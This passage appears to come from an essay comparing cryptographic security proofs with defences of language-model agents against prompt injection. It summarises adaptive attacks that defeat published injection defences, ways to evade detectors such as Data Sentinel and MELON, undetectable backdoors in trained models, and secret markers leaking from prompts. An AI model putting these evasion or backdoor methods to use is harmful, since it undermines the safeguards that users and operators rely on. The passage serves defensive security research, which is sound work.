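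The attacker should also be free to use anything it learned at lower settings. Finding a 56-bit key doesn't help anyone find a 128-bit key, but Yin and colleagues' attacker reached Terra only by practising on weaker models. If practice at a low setting makes the next one easy to break, the attacker can work up through the settings one at a time.

Researchers can measure how much effort an attack takes only if it succeeds, so they need successful attacks at every level of the setting they test. Cryptographers can start with keys so short that a laptop finds them in seconds, and check that each extra bit doubles the search time. Developers could similarly weaken a defence until attacks on it succeed reliably, then turn the setting up one step at a time and record how much more effort each step requires from the attacker.

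## Reductions and hardness assumptions in cryptography

Breaking short keys on a laptop shows how quickly known attacks slow down as keys grow, but not whether better attacks exist. To cover unknown attacks, cryptographers use a reduction, as Goldwasser and Micali did when they tied their scheme to a hard problem in number theory. The proof treats any successful attacker as a sealed program, without assuming anything about how it works, and builds around it a second program that solves the hard problem.

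### Stretching a short key

The one-time pad hides a message perfectly, but its key must be as long as the message. Suppose two people share only a 128-bit key k, and one wants to send the other a 256-bit message. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Rosulek, 2019) describes the obvious remedy. The sender computes G(k), where G is a public function that turns 128 bits into 256, and XORs it with the message. The receiver also computes G(k) and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the message.

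G(k) cannot be truly random, because G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. An attacker with unlimited time could list all of G's possible outputs and check whether a given string is among them. The scheme therefore needs G to be a pseudorandom generator, which means that no attacker with realistic resources can tell its outputs from random strings. This requirement is also defined by a game, in which the challenger gives a program called a distinguisher either G(s), for a random s, or a truly random string of the same length. The distinguisher tries to tell which it received, and its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "generator" in the two cases.

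A function G that writes its input twice fails this test, because a distinguisher can compare the two halves of the string. They always match if the string came from G, but match with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸ if it is random. Encryption with this G is also insecure, because an eavesdropper who XORs the two halves of the ciphertext cancels the key and learns the XOR of the two halves of the message.

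### The proof, game by game

The theorem is that if G is a pseudorandom generator, the scheme hides one message. The secrecy game is IND-CPA without encryption queries, because the key encrypts only one message. The attacker A submits m₀ and m₁, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which.

Shoup organises such proofs as a sequence of games. The first is the real game, and the last is one that nobody can win more than half the time. The proof bounds how much A's chance of winning can change from each game to the next.

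**Game 0** is the real game. The challenger flips a coin to choose m₀ or m₁ and XORs the chosen message with G(k). Let w₀ be the probability that A wins.

**Game 1** is the same, except that the challenger uses a truly random 256-bit string r in place of G(k). Let w₁ be the probability that A wins this game.

In Game 1, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption. Both messages are equally likely to have produced it, so w₁ = ½ even if A has unlimited computing power.

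To bound the gap between w₀ and w₁, the proof builds a distinguisher D, which receives a 256-bit string z and guesses whether z came from G.

1. D starts A and receives m₀ and m₁ from it.
2. D flips a coin to choose one of the messages, XORs it with z, and gives A the result.
3. A guesses which message D chose.
4. D answers "generator" if A is right and "random" if A is wrong.

If z came from G, A is playing Game 0, so D answers "generator" with probability w₀. If z is random, A is playing Game 1, and D answers "generator" half the time. D's advantage is therefore w₀ − ½. If A wins Game 0 75% of the time, D has advantage 0.25 and runs for barely longer than A.

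Let ε be the largest advantage that any distinguisher with this much time can have against G. Then A wins with probability at most ½ + ε, so its advantage, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is at most 2ε.

Rosulek derives the same factor of two differently. He compares a challenger who always encrypts m₀ with one who always encrypts m₁, with the one-time pad as an intermediate stage. Only two steps in the proof depend on G: replacing its output with a random string, and later putting it back. If an attacker's probability of giving a particular answer differs by 0.5 between the two challengers, it must therefore differ by at least 0.25 at one of those steps.

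### Steps that can fail by accident

Other schemes, such as the randomised one described earlier, need a different kind of step. In that scheme, each message's pad comes from a keyed function and a fresh random string R. The proof first replaces the keyed function with an ideal one, which gives an independent random pad for each new R. A distinguisher like D shows that this replacement changes the attacker's chance of winning by at most some small ε.

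Next, the proof gives the challenge message a fresh random pad. This makes no difference unless the challenge uses the same R as one of the attacker's queries. Shoup bounds the effect with the Difference Lemma. If two games run identically unless some event F occurs, the probabilities of winning them differ by at most the probability of F. Here F is the repeated R, which has probability at most 2⁻⁹⁸ with a 128-bit R and 2³⁰ queries.

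The attacker wins the last game with probability ½, so it wins the real one with probability at most ½ + ε + 2⁻⁹⁸. Earlier, the figure 2⁻⁹⁸ applied only to an attacker who waits for R to repeat. The proof's bound adds ε and applies to every attacker within the budget.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on an assumption that nobody has proven. Rosulek writes that there are no proven examples of pseudorandom generators, only candidates that have withstood public attempts to break them. Proving one of them secure would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

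The theorem also applies only to the game in which it was proved. In that game, the two people share a uniformly random key, keep it secret and use it once. If they encrypt two messages with the same G(k), an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the messages. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering either, such as changing $100 to $900 in transit.

Stebila (2025), in *Primitives*, lists five steps in this style of work: defining the inputs and outputs, defining the security game, defining the scheme, stating the exact bound to prove, and writing the proof. If the game is defined incorrectly, the theorem can be correct but address the wrong kind of attack.

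### Tightness

A reduction is tight if the program it builds is almost as fast and successful as the attacker it runs. The proof for G loses only a factor of two, or one bit of security, but other proofs lose far more.

Suppose a service has 2⁴⁰ users, each with their own key, and an attacker wins by breaking any one key. A simple proof builds a distinguisher that picks one user at random and places its own challenge under that user's key. The attacker targets that user with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so the distinguisher's advantage is 2⁴⁰ times smaller than the attacker's. Proofs that change one message at a time similarly lose a factor that grows with the number of messages.

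If the underlying assumption gives 128 bits of security, an attacker who spends t operations has an advantage of at most t/2¹²⁸. A proof that loses a factor of 2⁴⁰ then guarantees only that the advantage against the scheme is at most t × 2⁴⁰/2¹²⁸ = t/2⁸⁸, or 88 bits of security.

| Attacker's operations | Bound from a tight proof | Bound after losing 2⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁸ | 2⁻²⁸ (about one in 270 million) |
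| 2⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 2⁻⁸ (one in 256) |
| 2⁸⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 (no guarantee) |

A million computers, each doing a billion operations a second, would perform 2⁸⁸ operations in about 10,000 years. That may still be a comfortable margin, but it is far less than the 10¹⁶ years that 128-bit security would imply.

The loss sometimes corresponds to a real attack, as when Bernstein's attacker checks each guess against 2⁴⁰ AES keys at once. In other cases nobody knows an attack that exploits the gap, and the loss may come only from the method of proof. A cautious designer can cover the loss by choosing an underlying problem with 168 bits of security. This takes little extra computation with AES, which has a version with a 256-bit key, but an RSA key would have to grow well beyond 3,072 bits. Asymptotic proofs can hide this gap entirely, because a negligible advantage stays negligible after such a loss.

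### What makes an assumption worth relying on

The usefulness of a reduction depends on the assumption it relies on. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) illustrates the danger of a poor assumption with a conversation between two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice can prove her new signature scheme secure by assuming that nobody can forge a signature after seeing many genuine ones. Bob asks whether this assumption is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure.

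Naor judges an assumption by whether someone could publicly show it to be false. Ideally, the designer publishes a short challenge that anyone may try to solve, and anyone can check the answer. Naor sorts assumptions by how hard the answer is to check.

| Assumption | How someone could refute it | Naor's class |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring products of two large primes is hard | Publish the factors, which anyone can multiply | Efficiently falsifiable |
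| A given function is a pseudorandom generator | Sort published strings into random and generated ones, for a referee who knows the answers | Falsifiable |
| A given cipher resists an attacker who chooses the queries | Submit an attack program, which the referee has to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Anyone who outputs a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent linking them | No known test | None of these |

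Even for factoring, a single published number can be an inadequate test. A method that factors only one number in a million would refute a strong form of the assumption, but it would almost certainly fail on that number. Naor's solution is to publish a hash function and a target value, and to accept the factors of any suitable number that hashes to the target. Many numbers do, so the solver can look for an easy one, and the referee can still check the answer with a multiplication and a hash. The assumption in the table's last row is hard to refute for a different reason. A program that outputs such pairs doesn't refute it, because some other program might be able to extract the exponent.

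By this standard, the best reductions start from a scheme that is awkward to test and end at a problem that is easy to test. Common ciphers have no such reduction. Naor observes that AES is several orders of magnitude faster than ciphers built on factoring, but that its security reduces to no assumption simpler than "AES is secure". People trust it anyway because it is public, a huge number of systems depend on it, and cryptanalysts have spent decades attacking it. Naor concedes that his classification ignores this history, although a public challenge lets people start building a similar history for a new scheme.

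When many schemes rely on the same hardness assumption, each attempt to break it tests all of them, whereas an assumption invented for one paper may never attract a serious attacker. Trained models have no comparable assumption to share.

### SIKE

Pooling also means that schemes can fail together. Supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), introduced in 2011, lets two people agree on a key over a public channel by using secret maps between elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022, SIKE, a scheme built on SIDH, reached the fourth round of a search for encryption that resists quantum computers, run by the US standards agency NIST. By the end of that month, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) had broken SIKE.

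According to the slides for their later talk, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best previous general attack takes roughly the fourth root of p steps, where p is a prime number that sets the scheme's size. For SIKEp434, the smallest proposed version, p has 434 bits, so that attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. The new attack took about ten minutes on one processor core.

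The weakness was that each person also publishes what their secret map does to certain points on the curve, so that the other can complete the calculation. Castryck and Decru used these points, together with a result by Kani about maps from products of elliptic curves, to recover the secret. The assumption had always been that finding the map is hard even when these points are public. The slides also mention earlier attacks on versions with unbalanced parameters, so there had been some warning. According to *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, a second group found such an attack independently, although one of its members had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project.

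Increasing the security parameter did not help much. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that the first version of the attack broke SIKEp434 in under an hour and SIKEp751, the largest parameter set, in about 20 hours. By the fourth-root estimate, SIKEp751 should have been about 2⁷⁹ times harder to break than SIKEp434. The same code took under five minutes to solve a Microsoft challenge with a $50,000 prize. That challenge was much like the ones Naor recommends, and its solution could be checked immediately, but its remaining unsolved until then gave no indication of how close anyone was to finding the attack.

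Any proof that reduced a scheme to the SIDH problem is still valid. It just no longer protects anyone, because the condition is false.

### A lemma that was false

A proof can also be wrong. KINDI, another candidate in the same NIST process, lets a sender transmit a key in encrypted form. It was meant to be safe even if an attacker could submit altered ciphertexts and watch how the receiver reacts. Receivers usually protect against this by re-encrypting the decrypted value and checking that the result matches the ciphertext they received. KINDI's designers left out this check, which made decryption faster, because they had a lemma that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key.

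*CryptanalysisBench* reports in 2026 that the lemma is false. Small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key unchanged, and the language model Claude Mythos 5 used the receiver's reactions to such changes to recover the secret key. As far as the researchers know, nobody had published the error before.

Errors like this survive partly because proofs are long and experts abbreviate them. In *Resources for Writing Security Proofs*, nmohnblatt points out that authors often write that a claim follows from "a simple reduction" to spare readers the routine parts. Computer-checked proofs, such as the one for compiling ML-KEM, can't skip those parts, but they take a lot of work and few schemes have them.

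### How much a proof is worth

These cases support a general objection to the phrase "provably secure". A scheme may have a security proof and still offer little assurance if the reduction is loose, the assumption is new and tailor-made, or nobody has checked the argument. A buyer who hears only that a proof exists can't tell whether any of these problems applies.

One part of the reply is to state the conditions in full. *On Cryptographic Assumptions* takes complexity theory as its model, considering it unthinkable in that field for a paper to claim a conditional result without naming the condition. The other part is that even a conditional proof rules out a large class of mistakes. Anyone who had tried to reduce the security of the tag scheme with numbered blocks to that of its keyed function would have got stuck and found the three-tag forgery while looking for the reason.

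I find the reply convincing as far as design goes.

Proofs offer less protection against flaws outside a scheme's design. Of the 14 schemes that language models broke at full strength in *CryptanalysisBench*, only two had a design flaw. Two others had gaps in their specifications, and the remaining ten had programming errors that no proof about the design would have covered.

### Cryptanalysis by language models

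Those 14 were among 142 schemes for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. The test, published in July 2026, also included 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Five models had two hours for each task. Of the 49, each model succeeded on between 32 (GLM-5.2, an open model) and 42 (Mythos 5). Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, which makes Mythos 5, but a program checks every attack, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

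The clearest new attack is on SpoC, which encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. Two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, found it independently. When both the message and its accompanying data are empty, one version of SpoC skips an initial scrambling step. An attacker who requests one encryption of an empty message and one of a short message can work out the scheme's internal state, run the scrambling backwards, and recover the 128-bit key.

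No model broke SIKE within two hours. Given sixteen hours, Mythos 5 broke it in 8.9 hours by implementing the Castryck–Decru attack. In most failures on the known cases, as with SIKE, the model had identified the weakness but ran out of time to write a working program.

It is harder to tell whether the models can invent methods. One test used AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attacker must recover a secret from outputs of the scheme's core function, computed on that secret under different public values, and the task is harder with fewer values. Four of six models recovered the secret with 25 or more values, and two of them used a trick that isn't in the published attack. None succeeded with 15 or 11 values, where the published attack still works.

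These results change how much evidence a failed attempt to refute an assumption provides. A scheme that few people ever examined had little evidence behind it, and a model can now examine it in an afternoon. For such schemes, the absence of a known attack before 2026 should count for little. AES has had decades of expert attention, and the models broke only versions with fewer rounds, using textbook methods. The benchmark gives no reason to trust full AES less, but it isn't strong evidence for its security either. The benchmark counts an attack on a secrecy game only if the attack wins at least 17 of 20 rounds of the game, so it would miss a method with a small advantage. It also can't register an attack that needs 2⁹⁰ operations.

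The models are also improving quickly. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 known cases, Opus 4.6 broke 30, and Mythos 5 broke 42. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests, so the benchmark has no score for either.

A broken assumption can also expose past messages, because anyone who stored the ciphertexts can then read them. Designers can limit this by deriving each key from two exchanges that rest on unrelated problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. When SIKE was broken in July 2022, someone who had paired it with an older method in this way would have lost only the extra protection it added.

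## What learned defences have in place of a hardness assumption

A cryptographic proof rests on a hardness assumption that other people can examine and attack. A learned defence has no such proof, so its developer can only claim that the model itself is hard to attack with prompt injection and support the claim with tests. We could still treat that claim as an assumption, since people rely on AES without a proof that reduces its security to a simpler problem.

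### The claim that a model is hard to inject

A usable version of the claim would specify the system, the attacker's budget and the winning rule. For example, a developer might state that no attacker who sends at most 1,000 emails and uses at most 10,000 hours of computing time can make a particular assistant call its payment tool more than 1% of the time. Anyone who found an email that succeeds more often could give it to a referee, who could run the assistant on it repeatedly and count the payment calls. The claim would therefore meet Naor's requirement that it be refutable, as long as the referee has access to the same model.

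Failed attacks on AES are evidence for the security of every system that uses it, while failed attacks on the assistant support only the claim about that assistant. That claim is also almost the same as the conclusion the user wants, like the assumption Bob questioned in Naor's story about the signature scheme.

AES also stays the same, while developers retrain their models and change the instructions and tools around them. Each change creates a new security claim, and failed attacks on the old model provide little evidence for it. But successful attack methods often carry over to the new model, as Yin and colleagues' attacker did to GPT-6-Luna.

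Finally, cryptanalysts have had decades to study AES, but a developer may replace a model after only a year or so. A claim about a training method would last longer, because other people could apply the method to many models and attack all of them. Researchers have already tested several defence methods this way.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They raised the success rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

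They used four kinds of adaptive attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to find promising changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the defended system's responses.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidate texts, which one language model rewrites and another scores, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
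- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest with more than 500 participants.

The table shows the results on *AgentDojo* scenarios. The static attack is a fixed template. The last column gives the median number of queries before the search first succeeded, leaving out scenarios where it never did. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

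| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (special markers around untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching (user's request repeated at the end) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
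| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The other four defences did no better on their own tests. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tried. Two defences against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed in at least 96% of cases. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret, also failed.

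Undefended Gemini offers about 3.7 bits of security, counting one query as one operation. Spotlighting adds about a tenth of a bit. PIGuard raises the total to about 6 bits, but the agent then completes 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. A query is a whole agent run, which takes far more computation than one AES encryption, but measured in bits, that difference is small compared with 128.

A low success rate for the static attack was also weak evidence that the underlying model was robust. The template never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

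At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual attempts failed. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, but 0.4% is one success in 250 attempts, so a few hundred contestants are enough to expect one.

These results don't measure how hard the defences are to break in everyday use, because the attackers could see how the system responded to each attempt, and sometimes a detector's confidence score. A stranger sending one email would see neither. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would necessarily fail in most of their scenarios. They warn against comparing the defences with one another, since the tests differed.

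They accept that a defence may rest on the attacker's limited computing power. But they argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, breaking it is nowhere near as hard as solving a cryptographic problem. By that standard, the claims for these twelve methods failed their first serious test.

### Newer trained defences

*PIPETTE* (2026) addresses the narrow range of attacks used in earlier training. It compared two methods for training attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded against the undefended model in 69% of training scenarios and RL-Hammer in 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the defended model was still vulnerable to the strongest of three new attacks 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith had apparently found a few strategies and reworded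 them thousands of times.

*PIPETTE* therefore keeps a list of the attack strategies found so far and rewards the attacking model for successes that don't come from a strategy on the list. The defender then trains on this broader collection of attacks, and a separate reward teaches it to keep working on the user's task.

The researchers tested the result with two adaptive searches, each allowed about 250 attempts per scenario across 40 scenarios. The stronger search is the type that Nasr and colleagues used. It succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in 92.5% of scenarios before the training and 10% after. Against Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate fell from 70% to 5%. Each rate halved between three and four times, while the company that expected 1,000 malicious emails needed more than 23 halvings.

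The attacker was also weaker than in the earlier study. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, while this study used a 4-billion-parameter model with no instructions about how *PIPETTE* works. The weaker attacker helps explain why the search succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios in the earlier study and 12.5% in this one. Part of the gap also comes from the target model, because *PIPETTE* used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that completes only about 40% of ordinary tasks and is often too weak to carry out the attacker's. Even without a defence, the search succeeded against it only 17.5% of the time.

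*RAISED* addresses a different problem: training makes models less likely to act on anything a tool returns. In one test, the original model fetched a verification code through its tools and changed its user's password. The trained model stopped at the verification step and asked the user for the code. *RAISED* keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on text that contains an injection. The second copy learns to match the next-token probabilities that the frozen copy assigns for the same text without the injection.

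The stated goal resembles a security definition. The defended model should complete the user's task and the attacker's task as often on injected text as the original model does on clean text. But training only brings these rates closer on average, over injections the original model wrote, while a security definition would cover every injection within a budget.

On *AgentDojo*, the method reduced the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered ordinary usefulness by one percentage point. *RAISED* limits its claim to static attacks, which the attacker writes without reference to the defended model. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same type of test. The later search results for MetaSecAlign don't show that *RAISED* would fail in the same way, but the 1.0% result doesn't rule that out.

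### Theorems about hardness and learning

Theoretical results connecting computational hardness to machine learning mostly concern classifiers, which assign each input a label. Hardness helps the defender in some of these results and the attacker in others.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input fool every known classifier. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

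They prove that the third explanation is possible. They construct a task of sorting points in d-dimensional space into two classes. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a number of examples polynomial in d contains enough information to identify a robust one. But any learning algorithm that uses only averages over the data, such as the average value of some function of an example and its label, and never individual examples, needs a number of steps exponential in d to find the robust classifier. These algorithms include stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

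This result needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use the data in other ways. The task is also artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that language models are in this position. If they were, a developer might be unable to train a robust model even though one exists.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows how hardness can help the defender. The paper defines a game in which the challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input, and lets the attacker query the classifier. The attacker wins by changing the input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The paper then constructs a task in which each input carries a digital signature, which works like a message authentication tag except that anyone can check it with a public key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid.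 An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature for the altered input, but an efficient attacker can't if the signature scheme is secure.

The classifier needs the public key, but a learner normally receives only examples, so each example carries its own key. The task encodes this key so that an attacker could replace it only by changing more of the input than the rules allow. A second theorem covers classifiers that are not allowed to reject inputs. It gives a task where efficient attackers almost never succeed, but computationally unlimited attackers leave the classifier no better than guessing. Garg and colleagues also prove the converse, that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that hard computational problems exist.

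The proof is a reduction, but all the protection comes from checking signatures, which an ordinary program can do, and the underlying classifier is still vulnerable. The construction also assumes the attacker makes only small changes. Someone who sends an injected email writes the whole message, so they could include their own key and sign the text with it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same tool on the attacker's side. A dishonest trainer can modify any classifier so that it behaves normally except on inputs that carry a secret signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the classifier can detect the change. For one family of training methods, learning over random features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the model's weights and training data. In that case,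 the trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

A customer who buys a model therefore can't in general verify by inspecting it that no input makes it misbehave. This doesn't stop an honest developer from training a robust model. Ball and others (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt.

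### Secret markers and tags in prompts

Some defences put a secret into the prompt, which makes them look more like cryptography. Suppose the program around an assistant draws a fresh 128-bit marker for each conversation, places it before and after the user's instructions, and tells the model to obey only the text between the two copies. An attacker who doesn't know the marker has to guess it. If E is the event that one of q guesses is right, the Difference Lemma gives

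P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(E) + P(model obeys text outside the markers)

and P(E) is at most q/2¹²⁸. For 1,000 emails, that is about 2⁻¹¹⁸, with no hardness assumption at all. The second term is just the attack success rate of a model that has been told to ignore the email. A longer marker makes the first term smaller and doesn't affect the second. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text instead, and the search attack in the table above still succeeded 99% of the time.

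Authentication tags have the same limit. A program could compute a tag for each genuine instruction, and a reduction would show that no efficient attacker can produce a valid tag for a new one. But if the model checks the tags, it has to carry out a long exact calculation while reading text meant to mislead it. If ordinary code checks them, the check establishes where each instruction came from, which is information the code usually has already, and the model still reads the untagged email in the same sequence of tokens. The code could also refuse every action that lacks a tag, but that defence would be isolation.

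A marker in a prompt is also less secret than a key, because the model reads the marker, whereas in message authentication only the code that computes tags holds the key. Fairoze and colleagues showed that models can leak such secrets. The models had been told to keep certain numbers private, but the numbers could be recovered from their replies about unrelated things.

Before the assistant processes a document, Data Sentinel gives a detector model the document and a secret string, with an instruction to repeat the string and ignore the document. If the detector doesn't repeat the string, the defence assumes that the document has hijacked the detector and flags the document. An attacker can evade this check without knowing the secret, by writing a document that leaves the detector able to repeat the string but still changes what the assistant does. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker found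 such documents and redirected the assistant to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same tool calls. The title of the paper that introduced it describes it as a "provable defense". On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the design, so the 95% figure is the relevant one.

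### Preempt

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov et al., 2025) uses a secret key to protect privacy instead of to prevent prompt injection, and it shows more clearly the limits of what a proof covers. The attacker is the company that runs the language model. A program on the user's device finds the sensitive values in a prompt, disguises them, and sends the result to the model. When the reply arrives, the program restores the values it can.

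The definition is a guessing game like IND-CPA, played with prompts. A leakage function specifies what the disguised prompt may reveal, such as the ordinary words around a card number, and it must give the same output for both of the attacker's prompts.

For values where only the format matters, such as names and card numbers, the program uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. In a test with 31 questions about retrieved documents, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly with this encryption, but only 71% when the program replaced the values with AES ciphertexts. The security proof for this part is a reduction, which replaces the values one at a time and shows that anyone who can tell the two prompts apart can also break the encryption.

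This encryption is deterministic, however, and each user keeps one key, so the same card number gets the same substitute in every prompt. The company can see when two prompts mention the same card. An attacker can win the IND-CPA game against any deterministic scheme by making this comparison, so the guarantee can cover many prompts only if the leakage function allows such repetitions to be revealed.

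Ages and salaries need different treatment because the model has to calculate with them. The program replaces each with a random nearby number, and a parameter ε controls how far the number tends to move. For two values a distance l apart, no output is more than e^(lε) times as likely from one as from the other. The published theorem bounds the attacker's advantage by e^(lε) plus a negligible term. Since e^(lε) is never below 1 and no advantage can exceed 1, that bound rules nothing out for prompts that differ in an age or salary. The condition on the outputs does imply a useful bound:

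advantage ≤ (e^(lε) − 1) / (e^(lε) + 1)

With ε = 1, this is 0.46 for ages one year apart and 0.9999 for ages ten years apart. With ε = 0.1, the figures are 0.05 and 0.46. The guarantee hides small differences but not large ones, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues intend. However, ε is a poor security parameter, because lowering it also makes answers less accurate. In a test on financial reports, GPT-4o's median error was 4% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.1.

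Both guarantees depend on a language model to find the sensitive values. The proof treats this recogniser as ideal, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that its errors shouldn't count against the encryption. That is a fair way to judge the encryption, but the user relies on the recogniser too. It found 97% of the distinct sensitive values in one translation test and 92% of the characters' names in summaries of books and films. The summaries had about eight names each, so on average roughly two names in every three summaries went to the company unchanged. If the game used the real recogniser, an attacker could choose two prompts that differ only in a name it misses, and win every time, however long the key is.

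## Chosen-ciphertext attacks and attackers who can query a language model

The attackers who broke the twelve published defences could see how a system responded to one attempt before writing the next. Cryptographers can describe this ability precisely. In the IND-CPA game the attacker can request encryptions, but a real receiver also decrypts whatever arrives, and its reaction may reveal something about the result. A stronger game therefore lets the attacker request decryptions too.

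### Decryption queries before and after the challenge

Cryptographers call this game indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack, or IND-CCA. It extends the IND-CPA game by letting the attacker request decryptions as well as encryptions. In the adaptive version, the attacker may request decryptions both before and after it receives the challenge ciphertext, which is the encryption of one of its two messages.

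The non-adaptive version allows decryptions only before the challenge. In *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, Shoup credits this version to Naor and Yung (1990), and the adaptive version to Rackoff and Simon and to Dolev, Dwork and Naor (both 1991). The challenger won't decrypt the challenge ciphertext, because that would give away the answer under any scheme. It must decrypt everything else, including a ciphertext that differs from the challenge by a single bit.

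The randomised scheme described earlier, which XORs each message with a pad computed from the key and a fresh random string R, is secure in the non-adaptive game but not in the adaptive one. In the non-adaptive game, decryptions before the challenge reveal the pad for each R the attacker tries, but the challenge almost certainly uses a new R.

A single decryption after the challenge breaks the scheme. Suppose one message is all zeros and the other is all ones. The attacker flips the last bit of the challenge ciphertext and asks for the decryption of the result. The pad cancels, and the attacker gets back either zeros ending in a one or ones ending in a zero. It wins every time, so its advantage is 1, however good the pads are.

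An attacker can do harm by altering a ciphertext, even without receiving a decryption. Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, gives the example of a sealed auction in which the lowest bid wins and bidders encrypt their bids with the simplest form of RSA. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the ciphertext of a bid m is mᵉ modulo n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. Anyone can multiply this ciphertext by (9/10)ᵉ, also modulo n, to get a valid encryption of 0.9m. If Alice bids a multiple of 10, a rival can therefore underbid her by 10% without learning her bid.

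Cryptographers call a scheme non-malleable if nobody can turn one ciphertext into another that decrypts to a related message. Shoup notes that this property, when properly formulated, is equivalent to security against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

### A server's error message as an oracle

Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that a server's error messages can be enough to carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack. Such attacks had been easy to dismiss as theoretical, since no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers.

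His example was SSL 3.0, a protocol that protected connections between web browsers and servers. The browser chose a secret, put it into a standard format, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it. A correctly formatted message starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, another zero byte, and the secret. If a decrypted message did not fit this format, the server sent an alert and closed the connection; otherwise it continued. Anyone could therefore send the server a ciphertext and learn whether it decrypted to a correctly formatted message.

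An attacker who has recorded somebody's encrypted secret m can multiply the ciphertext by sᵉ, for a number s of its choice, and send the result to the server. The server decrypts this to the remainder of s × m after division by n. If no alert comes back, the remainder starts with the bytes 0 and 2, so it lies in a narrow, known range. Since the attacker knows s, this limits what m can be. After a few successes, the attacker can choose each s so that the next success halves the remaining range, until only one value is left.

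The attack uses most of its queries to get the first few successes. Bleichenbacher assumed that a random number has the right format about once in 364,000 tries. For a 1,024-bit key, he expected to need three successes at that rate and then about 11,000 queries for all the halving, a total of roughly a million, or 2²⁰. In his tests against a simulated server, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. A server that answered 100 queries a second would answer a million in about three hours.

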